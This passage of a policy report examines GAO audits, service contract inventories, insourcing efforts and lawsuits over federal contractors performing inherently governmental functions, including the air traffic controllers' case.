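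One of the six was for technical support in developing nuclear detection equipment. Officials told GAO that they mainly tracked whether tasks were completed and how much money was available, and they identified no steps to deal with the contractor's possible access to sensitive information. Since its award in September 2018, one of the eight contracts had gone without a certified contracting officer's representative, the official who supervises a contractor from day to day. Purchasing officials in one part of the department said they had previously relied on the contractor to report any work it was doing outside the contract.

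The other two contracts had safeguards that look fairly easy to copy. Under one, the contractor helped answer Freedom of Information Act requests, but only users with a federal employee's credentials could approve a response in the software. Under the other, for maintaining unmanned aircraft, government staff at the site reported directly to the program office so that they would not give the contractor unauthorized tasks.

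GAO found much the same at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Its *VA Acquisition Management* (2024) draws on 12 contracts that VA's data identified as needing extra attention. Contracting officers on 11 of them said their oversight went no further than ordinary contract administration. The day-to-day supervisors said they supervised these contracts no differently from others. On one contract, two such supervisors were responsible for about 850 contractor employees, with some help from 40 to 45 government project managers. GAO's complaint was that VA had no way of knowing whether this was enough people, though GAO did not say it was too few.

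### Missing and misleading records

Without records, neither an auditor nor a new supervisor can tell whether an official made an independent decision. In 1991 GAO looked for such records at the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing, which had fewer than 50 employees and got all its support services from one nonprofit contractor. GAO chose seven of the office's 44 task orders at random and asked for the contractor's report and a document showing that the office had applied its own judgment. In six of the seven cases, the office either had not prepared a formal report by its own responsible officer or could not find one.

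There were sometimes good reasons for the missing documents. Two of the testing programs had been canceled, and officials said they had used two other reports only as background. The most worrying case concerned aircraft that support troops on the ground. The office had sent Congress a report virtually identical to the contractor's in organization and conclusions, without mentioning the contractor. GAO later received documents showing that the office had worked actively with the contractor and helped develop the report. GAO still thought the omission was misleading, but it no longer had reason to suspect that the office had simply adopted the contractor's work. The Defense Department objected that missing documents did not suggest contractors were doing work reserved for government officials, and this case gave that objection some support.

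In other cases, the file was complete but the work got no special supervision. Two of VA's nine purchasing organizations required officials to record on a checklist, before each large service contract, whether the work was reserved, closely associated or critical. GAO examined four contracts from these organizations, and all had a signed checklist. On two, officials had recorded that the work was critical or closely associated, but the letters appointing the day-to-day supervisors did not mention it. GAO read appointment letters for ten contracts across its whole sample, and none mentioned that the work needed extra attention.

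VA's contract codes were also unreliable. Contracting officers on six of the 12 contracts said that the department had wrongly coded them as critical or closely associated, and VA corrected the records. Its construction office then reviewed 43 contracts with such codes and found that 42 were wrongly coded. These errors exaggerated the amount of sensitive work, and the heads of two VA purchasing organizations said they had no such contracts. But with such unreliable codes, VA will have trouble finding the contracts that do need attention.

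Until March 2019, Homeland Security staff used an assessment that calculated how many federal employees each contract needed. Officials said the department dropped it because staff had learned how to plan for oversight. GAO requested 75 of these assessments, and for 25 of them the department either could not produce the document or produced one without the information behind the calculation. On the replacement form, officials certify that they have enough staff but do not have to work out how many they need. GAO read nine completed forms for work closely associated with inherently governmental functions. None included a calculation of the number of supervisors, and only two described any safeguards.

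NNSA could produce the form stating that a contract included no work reserved for government employees for only eight of the 12 contracts in its sample. The form did not require contracting officers to record how they would supervise a risky contract, and GAO found that nobody checked whether the planned supervision took place. This would matter more in a secret program, because few people outside the agency could notice that a contractor's role had grown.

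### Too few employees

The officials auditors interviewed seldom defended these arrangements as ideal. In 1991 GAO asked 48 of them about the questioned headquarters contracts. Twenty-six said their agency had too few employees to do the work, and only four said it had enough. Nineteen said their agency lacked the expertise, while ten thought it had enough. EPA budget officials said the White House budget office approved money for contracts much more readily than it approved new positions. Even the Energy Department's inspector general hired contractors to do audits. The law allowed this, but the office's staff told GAO they would have preferred government employees, who would have cost less and been easier to control.

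Later audits describe similar limits. An official told GAO in 2011 that Congress let the Federal Transit Administration spend program money on contractors to oversee its grants, but not on hiring employees to do so. The law limited NNSA to 1,690 federal employees. Its spending on support contracts rose by nearly 40 percent between 2010 and 2018, to about $193 million, which officials attributed to larger budgets, more work on modernizing nuclear weapons and a lower cap on staff.

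Officials at different agencies, almost 30 years apart, blamed a shortage of staff, and the limits on hiring were real. This is good support for Guttman's view of personnel ceilings, even though officials have some interest in giving that explanation, since the alternative is to admit that they ignored the rule. Some of the contracts also met temporary needs for which permanent hiring would have made little sense.

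### What agencies changed afterward

GAO cannot order agencies to change, so its findings matter only if agencies or Congress act on them. In 1991 GAO recommended that OMB clarify its guidance, write a short list of functions that agencies should never contract out, and have each agency add its own. OFPP's 1992 policy letter largely met the first two recommendations, but OMB opposed requiring agencies to add to the list. It also opposed GAO's suggestion that civilian agencies manage staff within a budget, without personnel ceilings, the proposal aimed most directly at the cause officials had described.

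In 2011 GAO asked OMB to give agencies a deadline for writing the procedures that the new Policy Letter 11-01 required. It also asked OMB to add two catch-all spending categories to its guidance on risky contracts, because those categories made up 30 percent of civilian agencies' spending on professional and management support. OMB generally agreed, but VA officials later told GAO that they knew of no work on such procedures at their department between 2012 and 2023.

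NNSA has the best record on paper. GAO lists five of its six 2019 recommendations as implemented, including both about supervising risky contracts. NNSA's revised form now contains an oversight plan, and another form includes a reminder to supervisors that contractors must not do reserved work. GAO had also asked for a process to verify that officials carried out their plans, and it closed that recommendation based on the same two forms. Written plans are easier to check, but the forms do not show that anyone checks whether officials follow them.

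In the recommendation that remains open, GAO asked NNSA to report, as the law requires, how many contractor employees had worked on the same contract for more than two years. The agency says it has no access to contractors' personnel systems. GAO wanted the figure partly because it could help show whether people hired as contractors were in effect working as agency staff.

Homeland Security agreed with two of GAO's six recommendations from 2020 and rejected the other four. It carried out the two that December, and its form now lists possible safeguards and requires officials to say which ones they will use. In GAO's latest updates, from 2024, three of the rejected recommendations were still open, including one for guidance on working out how many employees a contract needs. GAO had closed the fourth as not implemented, after the department abolished the purchasing review that GAO wanted it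 to improve.

VA agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations. By August 2025 it had carried out the three that concerned its data and yearly contract reviews. It had also written procedures for identifying and supervising sensitive contracts, but had not issued the directive that would formally put them into effect. Two recommendations remained open, one on whether VA has enough supervisors and one on training. In February 2026 VA told GAO that it had paused work on the training courses because the FAR was being rewritten. The rewrite may eventually make the supervision rules clearer.

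Agencies have generally been more willing to improve forms and data than to work out how many supervisors they need, which might require them to hire more people or give up some contracts. An agency can therefore carry out most of GAO's recommendations and still depend on its contractors' judgment.

### What the samples can show

None of these audits measures how often contractors do reserved work across the government. GAO chose most of the contracts by judgment, usually because they looked risky.

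| Audit | Contracts examined | How GAO chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Three civilian agencies, 1991 | 108 consulting contracts | At random |
| Pentagon testing office, 1991 | 7 of 44 task orders | At random |
| Five civilian agencies, 2011 | 230 work statements, plus 12 contracts or orders in depth | By judgment, partly by looking for descriptions that suggested sensitive work |
| NNSA, 2019 | 12 of 407 support contracts | By judgment, to cover different sizes and offices |
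| Homeland Security, 2020 | 8 contracts in depth | By judgment, from contracts needing extra attention |
| VA, 2024 | 12 contracts | By judgment, from contracts that VA's data identified as sensitive |

GAO had sought out closely associated services, so its 2011 finding that more than half of the work statements asked for them is not an estimate for all federal support contracts. The share across all those contracts may well be lower.

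The 108 contracts from 1991 come closest to a fair sample, and GAO questioned 28 of them, about a quarter. But GAO did not intend that share to represent even the agencies it visited, and it counted contracts that seemed inconsistent with guidance, a much looser test than proof of a violation. For ten of the 28, that guidance included EPA policy issued after the contracts were awarded.

A sample chosen by judgment can still prove that a problem occurs. For example, a single work statement shows that NNSA's checks could let through a contract asking a company to award other contracts. Small samples are also more informative when auditors can trace a problem to a department-wide cause. VA had no department-wide instructions for supervising sensitive contracts, so its supervisors probably did little more on the contracts that GAO did not examine.

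GAO chose contracts where it expected trouble, but found few work statements that plainly asked for work reserved for government employees. Blatant violations on paper are therefore probably uncommon, at least in support contracts. This is weaker evidence of what contractors do in practice, because GAO relied mostly on documents and interviews, and officials usually said that they were in control.

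A rubber-stamp approval is especially hard to detect from a file. GAO came closest to checking for one at the Pentagon's testing office, where it compared the contractor's reports with the office's own. Only one of the seven task orders had a separate government report that differed materially from the contractor's. For most of the others, GAO could not tell whether officials had reviewed the work thoroughly or simply accepted it.

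## Service contract inventories and what agencies did with them

GAO's file audits covered a small number of contracts, mostly ones it expected to be troublesome. For a broader check, Congress required agencies to list their service contracts every year and review whether any contractor on the list was doing work reserved for government employees. These lists, called service contract inventories, are the closest thing the government has to a routine check on the ban after an agency has signed a contract. The Army's thorough review found the equivalent of more than 2,000 full-time contractor jobs that violated the ban. Most other agencies looked less closely and found little.

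### The two inventory laws

The defense law is section 4505 of title 10 of the United States Code, formerly section 2330a. Congress added the inventory requirement in 2008. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2012), each entry is supposed to give the contractor's function, the organization that needs the work, the funding source and the number of contractor employees in full-time equivalents. One full-time equivalent is one person working full time for a year.

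The military departments and defense agencies then have 90 days to review their parts of the list. They must ensure that it includes no inherently governmental functions and, as far as practicable, no functions closely associated with them. They must also identify work that the department should consider insourcing. In 2011 Congress began requiring a written plan, with an enforcement mechanism, for using the inventory in staffing and budget decisions.

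The civilian law is section 743 of the 2010 appropriations act, which according to OMB applies to 49 agencies. It is less strict about closely associated functions, requiring only that agencies give them special management attention, but stricter in other respects. GAO's *Civilian Service Contract Inventories* (2012) lists what each agency must check, including whether it has safeguards to stop a contractor's job from growing into reserved work, whether contractors perform critical functions in a way that could cause the agency to lose control of its mission, and whether it has enough staff to manage its contracts. Agencies send the inventory to OMB by December 31, review it within 180 days and publish a report on what they did as a result.

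Under both laws, the agencies that hired the contractors also review the contracts. At first, OMB did little to make them comply. One small agency, which supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., apparently compiled no inventory for either of the first two years. OMB reminded it of the duty but didn't pursue the matter further, because the agency accounted for well under 1 percent of civilian spending.

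### From a purchase to a decision

Information about a contract can be lost at every stage of this process. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2011) uses the example of a $400,000 systems engineering contract. Suppose the Navy signed it in 2009, and the contractor's engineers also helped prepare the program's budget request, which is a closely associated function.

The contracting officer enters the purchase in the Federal Procurement Data System, the government's central contract database. The database accepts only one service code for each contract action, so the officer picks the code for whatever accounts for most of the money. Here that is engineering, so the database doesn't record the budget work. If the Navy had bought the same help under a contract mainly for equipment, none of the services would have appeared in the inventory. The Army collected its data directly from contractors, and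 its inventory included about $5.5 billion in services bought under contracts that the database listed as purchases of goods.

The Navy next has to work out how many people the contract pays for, because the database does not record this. Under the Pentagon's formula for that year, it would assume that 51 percent of the $400,000 went to labor and divide that amount by an average cost of $131,000 per worker, to get 1.6 full-time equivalents. Such averages could be badly wrong for a particular contract. For one $23.6 million Army task order, the Army reported 264 full-time equivalents, while the formula gave 115.

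The contract then goes to a command for review, and the reviewers need to find the manager who asked for the work. But the database records the office that paid, which may not be the manager's office. An official at Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and maintains the service's weapons, told GAO that the right manager was often hard to identify and that managers applied the criteria inconsistently. The Air Force had sent its commands a spreadsheet of contracts and asked them to mark yes or no for whether each one included reserved work. Air Force headquarters found that about 40 percent of the contracts came back without adequate answers. In the Navy example, someone would identify the budget work at this stage only by remembering it or reading the work statement.

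The inventories are often out of date by the time officials can use them. In GAO's *DOD Contracted Services* (2018), Air Force officials said they planned their 2020 budget in early fiscal 2018, when the latest inventory they could use covered fiscal 2015. The Pentagon sent Congress its fiscal 2016 inventory summary almost eight months late.

The Army's system avoided some of these problems. Since 2005 the Army had asked contractors to report their own hours and functions, and a contractor doing several kinds of work under one order could file a separate record for each. The reports were still incomplete. At the command that runs Army bases, officials counted 10,639 more full-time equivalents than contractors had reported.

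Civilian agencies worked from the central database, and OMB initially let them leave out three items that the law required, including the role the services played and the number of contractor staff. From March 2012, OMB told them to code each new contract as mainly for closely associated, critical or other work. Reviewers could use these codes to find the right contracts if officials classified them correctly, but the codes at the Department of Veterans Affairs later proved unreliable.

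### What the reviews found

In January 2009 the Army set up a panel of personnel and purchasing officials to check how its commands had classified the work of their contractors. By November 2010 the panel had reviewed 24 of 26 commands and headquarters organizations. GAO reported that the panel had found about 2,357 contractor full-time equivalents performing inherently governmental functions, 45,934 performing closely associated functions, and another 1,877 working in effect as Army staff under personal services contracts that no statute authorized.

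The 2,357 figure is in full-time equivalents, so the number of people could be higher. It is a small share of the more than 100,000 full-time equivalents the panel reviewed. Two large commands had nearly half of that total but only 15 of the 2,357. The violations were therefore concentrated elsewhere in the Army, and a sample of a few commands could easily have missed them.

In reviews of the fiscal 2009 inventory, the Army identified 1,935 instances of contractors performing inherently governmental functions and the Air Force identified 91. The Navy identified none, apparently because it did not carry out the review. Its headquarters had told commands to report within 45 days but never followed up. Officials at two commands did not remember the instruction, and a third command told GAO it had done no review.

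The military services differed just as much over closely associated work. GAO's *DOD Inventory of Contracted Services* (2015) examined 17 categories of service that often include such work, mostly professional and management support. It compared what each part of the department spent in those categories in fiscal 2013 with the amount it reported as including closely associated functions.

| Organization | Spending in the 17 categories | Share reported as including closely associated work |
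|---|---|---|
| Army | $9.7 billion | Nearly 80% |
| Navy and other defense agencies | $10.7 billion | About 13% |
| Air Force Materiel Command | $2.7 billion | None |

For the second year in a row, the Air Force as a whole did not certify that it had reviewed its inventory, although it accounted for about a fifth of the Defense Department's spending on contracted services. Army Materiel Command reported that nearly 70 percent of its spending in these categories involved work closely associated with inherently governmental functions, while Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains ships, reported about 2 percent.

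Civilian agencies reported few problems. Forty of the 49 agencies reported on their first reviews, which covered fiscal 2010, and only five of the 40 identified any problem. Those five found three contracts that might include inherently governmental functions and 104 instances of work closely associated with such functions. Civilian agencies spent about $126 billion on services the following year.

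### Whether low counts mean compliance

An agency may report few problems because it follows the rule or because its reviewers miss the violations. Air Force Materiel Command provides the clearest test. It had found no closely associated work in two reviews, but GAO read the work statements for nine of its contracts and found such work in every one. Contractors were helping to prepare budget documents, acquisition strategies and technical evaluations. Air Force officials looked at the nine contracts again and agreed with GAO.

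GAO chose large contracts in categories where it expected to find this kind of work, so the result does not mean that all of the command's contracts included it. But the review missed all nine cases, so it was not detecting much of this work. In the Air Force's first inventory review, in early 2010, the same command had flagged 152 contract actions as possibly involving inherently governmental functions, although the official in charge was unsure how many were flagged correctly. The drop to zero probably had more to do with how the reviewers worked than with any change in what the contractors did.

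GAO examined 28 contract actions across the three services, and at least 12 appeared to include work closely associated with inherently governmental functions. Officials had identified one of the 12 before the award and two during the inventory review. Some defense officials told GAO that their colleagues still did not understand the definition. The Army required its staff to record before each award whether the work was closely associated, but the Navy and Air Force had no such requirement for their contract files. Under a separate Pentagon instruction, contracting officers in all three services had to record this in the procurement database. GAO checked 17 contracts awarded after that instruction took effect, and none had the required entry.

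The Navy's low figure is harder to interpret. Naval Sea Systems Command had flagged four of the nine contracts GAO sampled there. GAO agreed about two of the four, disagreed about one, and could not tell whether the other was flagged correctly. It also found one contract that the command had missed. The command's reviewers made mistakes in both directions, but they did catch some of the contracts that should have been flagged.

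The Army's 80 percent is not a reliable benchmark either. For eight of the ten Army contracts in the sample, GAO could not tell whether the review had covered them, because the Army's software had no field for a contract number. In another case, the Army used one approval form for a group of software contracts. The form marked a contract as closely associated with inherently governmental functions, although its work statement did not appear to include any such work. The Army may have overcounted this kind of work and the Air Force undercounted it. GAO's own test was also limited, because it relied on what the contracts asked for and did not check what the contractors did.

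Civilian agencies' results depended partly on how much they examined. Of the 25 agencies that gave a number, most had reviewed 50 or fewer contracts. The Transportation Department reviewed 42, from categories of service worth about $1.2 billion, and identified no work that was reserved for the government or closely associated with such work. Yet GAO's 2011 audit had found the department asking a contractor to prepare the government's own cost estimates. NASA chose only eight contracts, but they represented more than 70 percent of the $3.2 billion it spent on the two kinds of service it was studying. The Interior Department reviewed more than 2,000 contracts and was not among the five agencies that found a problem. GAO could not tell from the reports whether agencies were using contractors properly or had just reviewed them differently.

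Weak detection therefore better explains many of the low counts of closely associated work, and certainly the Air Force's. There is less evidence about inherently governmental functions. The Army and Air Force reported 2,026 instances of contractors performing them in fiscal 2009, but GAO never independently assessed whether those instances were classified correctly. It followed up on 12 cases that the two services had identified, and the Army eventually decided that it had misidentified two of its own. Better reviews might therefore remove some violations from the count as well as add others.

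### What followed a finding

When GAO checked on those 12 cases, contractors were still doing the work in eight, sometimes more than a year after the service had identified the problem. Six of the 12 cases involved Army systems coordinators, who represent weapons programs at the Pentagon, act as liaisons with Congress and write background papers for military staff. GAO later recorded how the services dealt with the remaining cases.

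| Work | Still a problem when GAO checked? | What the service did |
|---|---|---|
| Army systems coordinators (2 cases) | No | Gave the duties to military personnel |
| Army systems coordinators (4 cases) | Yes | Told the contractors not to represent the Army or attend meetings with members of Congress or their staff |
| Army engineering support | Yes | Ended the contract and gave up the function |
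| Army technology project manager | Yes | Decided that the position had been miscoded, and later gave up the function |
| Army warehouse supervisor | No | Decided that the work was not reserved |
| Air National Guard budget analysis | No | Had already insourced the work |
| Air National Guard financial analysis | Yes | Closed out the contract |
| Air National Guard policy advice | Yes | Rewrote the work statement |

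Government employees or military personnel took over the work in only three of the 12 cases. In one of those, the officials responsible for the contract had insourced the work without knowing about the finding. Officials on two of the eight unresolved cases did not know about the findings either. The original contracts in those two cases had expired, and contractors had continued the same work under new ones. The Air National Guard's later statement that it had closed out one of these contracts is therefore weak evidence that contractors stopped doing the work.

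Rewriting a contractor's job can be a proper fix. OFPP advises agencies to classify individual tasks, and a systems coordinator who only gathers information and drafts papers may be doing lawful work. The fix works only if a government employee takes over the tasks the contractor gives up. GAO's update does not identify who represented the Army in those four cases afterward.

The warehouse case was a waste of effort. The Army's panel apparently flagged the job because its description included the word "supervisor", though the contractor supervised only his own employees. A command official said it took two years to get the panel to change its decision.

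A more serious violation lasted about as long at Kwajalein Atoll, an Army site in the Marshall Islands, where 47 contractors made up the entire police force. They patrolled, issued citations, investigated misdemeanors and made arrests. OFPP lists making an arrest as an example of a sovereign power. An Army lawyer concluded in February 2010 that contractors could not perform some of these duties, but GAO reported in April 2012 that they were still doing so. The Army had transferred the work to government personnel by June 2013.

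Some civilian agencies acted faster, on a smaller scale. The Department of Health and Human Services planned to replace contractors with the equivalent of 36 full-time employees, and had reported finishing by September 2012. Its officials credited a review team drawn from several offices, which could settle staffing problems quickly. NASA insourced the equivalent of four employees. The Department of Homeland Security found that a contract for watch officers at a call center might include work reserved for government employees, and planned to insource 5.5 positions. It then delayed the move while it considered whether it needed the positions at all.

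The State Department identified a private security contract as possibly including inherently governmental functions, but kept the contractors after deciding that briefings before missions, video recording and closer oversight dealt with the risk. In its report, the department acknowledged that contractors sometimes worked outside direct government control, but called these periods temporary. OFPP's guidance is hardest to apply in cases like this, because supervision helps only if an official can intervene before the guards have to make a decision.

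### The Pentagon's insourcing drive

For a short time the Defense Department had a policy of taking work back from contractors and the money to do it. In April 2009 the Defense Secretary announced that he would reduce the department's reliance on contractors and pay for new civilian positions. Army commands used the panel's findings in some of their decisions. For example, the Training and Doctrine Command was bringing in-house five military analyst positions that the panel had identified.

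Most of the insourcing had other causes. The Air Force expected to base most of its decisions on cost. The command that runs Army bases said most of its fiscal 2010 insourcing would result from losing its legal authority to hire certain contract security guards. The Navy's figures were unreliable. Two of its commands had reported insourcing almost 500 positions because contractors were performing inherently governmental functions. But at one of them, 348 of 354 newly authorized positions should have been in a different category, for work the Navy keeps in government hands so its operations can continue without interruption.

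The insourcing drive soon ran into limits on the number of employees. In August 2010 the Defense Secretary announced plans to cut spending on support contractors by 10 percent a year for three years. The department also froze its civilian workforce at fiscal 2010 levels, which made it hard to hire replacements. In February 2011 the Secretary of the Army suspended all approved but incomplete insourcing actions. After that he had to approve each new one personally, based on a package that included a workload analysis and a business case.

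The effect is visible in the four unresolved systems coordinator cases. The command had asked in June 2011 for military personnel to replace the contractors and was still waiting for an answer. It could also have asked to hire civilians, but it had not submitted that request by January 2012, and an official called the process lengthy. Army officials also blamed the freeze for the delay at Kwajalein. GAO accepted that the difficulties were real but said they did not justify leaving reserved work with contractors.

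This supports Guttman's argument that personnel ceilings undermine the rule. The Army had identified the violations and, in these cases, said it wanted to correct them. A stricter review would not have helped, because the command had no quick way to get the people it needed.

In December 2011 Congress told the Department of Defense to have its components eliminate contractor positions responsible for inherently governmental functions, and to cut spending on work closely associated with those functions by 10 percent in each of fiscal 2012 and 2013. The department planned to measure the cuts with its inventory reviews, until GAO pointed out that the reviews did not contain the necessary spending data. Officials then switched to a broader budget category for advice and assistance. The military departments met the target on that measure, but that does not show how much they cut spending on closely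 associated work.

### An inventory without an owner

Insourcing decisions continued after the drive, and in September 2016 the Army delegated the authority to approve them in a memorandum. But the inventory had little influence on how the military planned its workforce. In 2014, GAO had recommended that each military department name an official responsible for putting the inventory to use, and the Pentagon agreed. By January 2018, the Army and Navy still had not done so, and the Air Force had named only an interim official. Navy officials told GAO they could not agree on how senior the person should be.

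GAO also looked at 14 documents that guided the departments' staffing and budget decisions. Only two, Army memorandums on insourcing from 2009 and 2010, directed officials to use the inventory. The departments generally still lacked the plans with an enforcement mechanism that Congress had required seven years earlier.

Army personnel officials said the inventory was their only detailed source on the size and cost of the contractor workforce and helped them answer questions from Congress. Navy and Air Force officials used it to estimate the number of contractors for the annual budget request. These uses required a department to measure its contractor workforce, but not to decide whether contractors should be doing the work.

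In May 2018 the Pentagon issued a checklist to help officials recognize work closely associated with inherently governmental functions in a proposed contract. GAO considered this enough to close two of its recommendations, but it only partly solves the Air Force's problem, because officials who misunderstand the definition can also fill in the checklist wrongly.

### The reporting duties today

In December 2016 Congress narrowed the defense inventory. The department had been collecting data on service purchases above about $150,000, but the new law set the threshold at $3 million and required data on only four groups of services: logistics, equipment, electronics and communications, and "knowledge-based" services such as engineering and management support. GAO calculated that if the department reported only the minimum, the inventory would cover about 2 percent of its service purchases and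 30 percent of the money.

There is a reasonable case for a shorter list. It lets reviewers spend more time on each contract, and Congress told them to focus on professional support, information technology, and special studies, where contractors are more likely to come close to reserved work. But the minimum leaves out research and development, which is a separate group, and the law also excludes research from the special studies that reviewers must focus on. A defense program to build AGI would probably buy much of its technical work as research, and those contracts could fall outside the required data even if they were very large.

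The government still publishes the inventories. Its *Service Contract Inventory* page has data for fiscal 2025, and each year's file since fiscal 2022 has covered both defense and civilian contracts. The file combines data from the procurement database and a system where contractors report their labor, which should give a better picture of the contractor workforce than the formula the Navy and Air Force once used. But if the procurement database still accepts only one service code per contract action, as it did in 2018, the inventory will still omit secondary tasks such as preparing a budget.

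The published file is also separate from the agencies' reviews. It can help outsiders find contracts that deserve attention, but they would need each agency's own report to learn whether anyone had reviewed the work and what the agency did as a result.

The FAR overhaul probably hasn't changed these duties much, because they come from statutes, which the FAR Council cannot repeal. The government's page still cites both inventory laws and the FAR subpart that implements the civilian one. Two later defense acts added related duties. The fiscal 2018 act requires the Pentagon to analyze its past spending on services and its future needs before it decides on new contracts. The fiscal 2026 act concerns how the department studies the effects of cutting its civilian staff, an issue that became pressing in 2025.

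### The staff cuts of 2025

An agency that wants to take work back from a contractor needs employees to do it, and most agencies now have fewer. According to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), nearly 378,000 people left 22 major agencies during 2025, while those agencies hired about 127,000. Their combined workforce shrank by more than 11 percent. Losses ranged from about 1 percent at Homeland Security to over 45 percent at the Department of Education, and 18 of the 22 lost more than a tenth of their staff.

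The Defense Department lost about 78,000 civilian employees, or roughly 10 percent. More than 46,000 of them left under deferred resignation programs, which let people take some months of paid leave before resigning. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) also describes a hiring freeze that began in early 2025 and was still in effect in January 2026. The department hired 33,781 civilians in 2025, a little more than a third of its usual number. It exempted some positions that help control contractors from the freeze, including contract auditors at the Defense Contract Audit Agency.

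These cuts very likely made insourcing harder. The 2010 freeze only kept the Pentagon's civilian workforce the same size, yet that was enough to leave known violations in place for a year or more. In 2025 the workforce shrank, and because the resignations were voluntary, the people who left were not necessarily the ones managers could most easily spare. If the only official who understood a contractor's work resigned, the contract could come closer to breaking the rule even though the contractor's work had not changed. An agency could avoid this by also cutting contracts, or by moving its remaining experts to the riskiest ones, but it would first have to know which contracts those were.

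Federal law bars the Defense Secretary from reducing planned civilian staffing without first analyzing seven effects, including workload, readiness, lethality and full cost. Dependence on contractors is not one of the seven, although an analysis of workload could cover it. GAO looked at 14 defense organizations that had planned reductions between fiscal 2023 and 2025. Eleven said they had done the analysis, but only the Missile Defense Agency could produce documents covering all seven effects. The fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to define the seven effects and issue guidance on how to study them.

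Officials told GAO that the requirement applied to the deferred resignations but not to the hiring freeze. GAO found that the analysis of the resignations might not have fully covered the seven effects, and that the department had no plan to assess what it could learn from the cuts. Some officials said better organization was an early benefit, and others said their remaining staff were overstretched.

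## Whether anyone outside the agency can enforce the rule

GAO can report that a contractor is doing inherently governmental work, but it cannot make the agency stop. A court could, but hardly anyone is entitled to bring the case. No statute gives outsiders a right to enforce the ban, and the general laws for challenging federal agencies and contracts exclude most people who might want to use them. An air traffic controllers' union probably got further than anyone else. It won twice in a district court, then lost after nearly 17 years of litigation.

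### No private right of action

A private right of action lets a private person sue to enforce a rule. Congress sometimes writes one into a statute, as in the Endangered Species Act, which lets "any person" sue over certain violations. If a statute has no such provision, a court may still infer a right to sue, but the Supreme Court has made this difficult. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a plaintiff has had to show from the statute itself that Congress meant to create both a personal right and a private remedy. Showing that the government broke a rule and harmed the plaintiff by doing so is not enough. Under *Sandoval*, an agency also cannot use a regulation to create a right of action that Congress did not authorize.

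The ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions creates no private right to sue. The FAIR Act defines the term and provides a way to dispute an agency's list of commercial activities, but it does not authorize suits over contracts. Courts usually take one limited remedy in a statute as a sign that Congress did not intend a broader one. The general ban is in the FAR, a regulation that provides no private remedy and, under *Sandoval*, could not create one by itself.

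The Office of Federal Procurement Policy stated that Policy Letter 11-01 creates no enforceable rights and that nobody should use it as a basis for challenging "any agency action or inaction". Even a plaintiff with some other right to sue would therefore struggle to have a court judge the agency by the letter's two tests. Courts have given weight to similar disclaimers. The Congressional Research Service's *Insourcing Functions Performed by Federal Contractors* describes a case in which the contractor Labat-Anderson relied partly on an executive order about contracting. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears many disputes over federal contracts, held that the order did not bind the executive branch, partly because it disclaimed any private right of action.

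Courts may not enforce even a clear statutory limit on contracting. Congress once restricted the Defense Department's use of fixed-price contracts worth more than $10 million to develop major systems, and AT&T sought damages, arguing that the Navy had violated the restriction. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most contract cases, ruled against the company in 2002. The statute's only enforcement provision was a quarterly report to the appropriations committees, so the judges concluded that Congress had meant to police the limit itself. The service contract inventory laws also rely on reports and reviews, and a court would probably read them the same way.

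### The Administrative Procedure Act

A plaintiff without a private right of action can try to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). It lets people harmed by a federal agency's action ask a court to set the action aside as unlawful, or as "arbitrary" and "capricious". A plaintiff who wins gets no damages, and the court usually just sends the decision back to the agency.

The agency's action must first be final, meaning it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The award of a contract probably qualifies. But a contractor may gradually take over an official's decisions over several years without the agency making a decision that a court could review. Much of what worried GAO's auditors was this kind of gradual shift.

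The plaintiff must also have standing under the Constitution, which requires a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the agency's action caused, and that a court ruling would probably remedy. An employee about to lose a job to a contractor has such an injury, but someone who simply objects to a consultant writing federal policy does not.

The plaintiff's interest must also arguably fall within the "zone of interests" that the relevant law protects or regulates. This test is usually lenient, but courts look mainly to the statute behind a rule, and Congress never enacted the general ban. It did pass the FAIR Act, but largely to open government work to private firms, so a federal employee trying to keep work from those firms is not an obvious beneficiary.

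The government has also argued that decisions about who should do its work are "committed to agency discretion by law", which would bar courts from reviewing them. That argument is weaker when applied to the ban than to most sourcing policy, because the FAR went through public notice and comment and its wording is mandatory.

Finally, the plaintiff has to sue in the right court. Since 2001 the Court of Federal Claims has had exclusive trial-level jurisdiction over suits by an "interested party" alleging a violation of law in connection with a procurement. Generally, only companies that have bid or expect to bid qualify as interested parties. The government can therefore argue that a suit over a contract belongs in that court, where most people cannot bring it.

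### The air traffic controllers' case

In 1993 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to hand its 115 least busy control towers to private operators. These "Level I" towers handled fewer than 35 takeoffs, landings and other operations an hour. About 1,500 government controllers had to train for busier towers, join the contractors or leave the field. In 1994 the National Air Traffic Controllers Association and two controllers sued, arguing that air traffic control was inherently governmental and that the FAA had broken OMB Circular A-76, the policy on contracting out commercial work.

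*National Air Traffic Controllers Association v. Secretary of the Department of Transportation* (Siler, 2011), the appeals court opinion that ended the case, recounts its history. The district court first dismissed the suit, holding that the law did not protect the plaintiffs' interests. The Sixth Circuit reversed in 1996, accepting that the union wanted to stop the FAA from privatizing inherently governmental functions as well as to save its members' jobs. This is about as favorable a ruling on standing as any opponent of outsourcing has won, but the court did not publish the opinion, which limits its weight as precedent.

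In 1998 the district court ruled for the controllers because the FAA had never properly determined, as Circular A-76 required, whether the work in these towers was inherently governmental. The judge told the FAA to do that analysis and did not decide the question herself.

The FAA continued privatizing towers, and the controllers sued again. In April 2000 the court found the FAA's analysis inadequate for a second time and sent it back to the agency. In June the court refused to end the existing contracts, so contractors kept running the towers even though the controllers had won the legal argument twice.

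Congress then amended the statute that let the FAA contract with states and local governments to run Level I towers. The 2003 amendment also let the FAA contract with any "qualified entity". The FAA argued that the amendment showed Congress did not consider the work inherently governmental, and in 2005 the district court agreed.

On appeal, the union argued that the amendment covered only towers handling pilots who navigate by sight. Judge Siler pointed out that, by the union's own account, no such towers existed. The union also argued that a "qualified entity" had to be a government body. Siler replied that the statute already covered state and local governments, so the new words had to mean someone else, such as a company.

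That left nine privatized towers that had allegedly grown too busy to count as Level I. By 2011, two of the three individual plaintiffs had retired and the third had moved to another tower. None of the three had worked at any of the nine towers, and the union could not name a member who had. The Sixth Circuit held that the plaintiffs no longer had standing. It added that another part of the statute permitted those contracts.

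The result seems legitimate, since Congress may decide which work the government must do itself. But the case gives little reason to expect a lawsuit to stop a contract. The court required only an analysis, and the plaintiffs moved on in their careers while they waited for it.

### Other suits by federal employees

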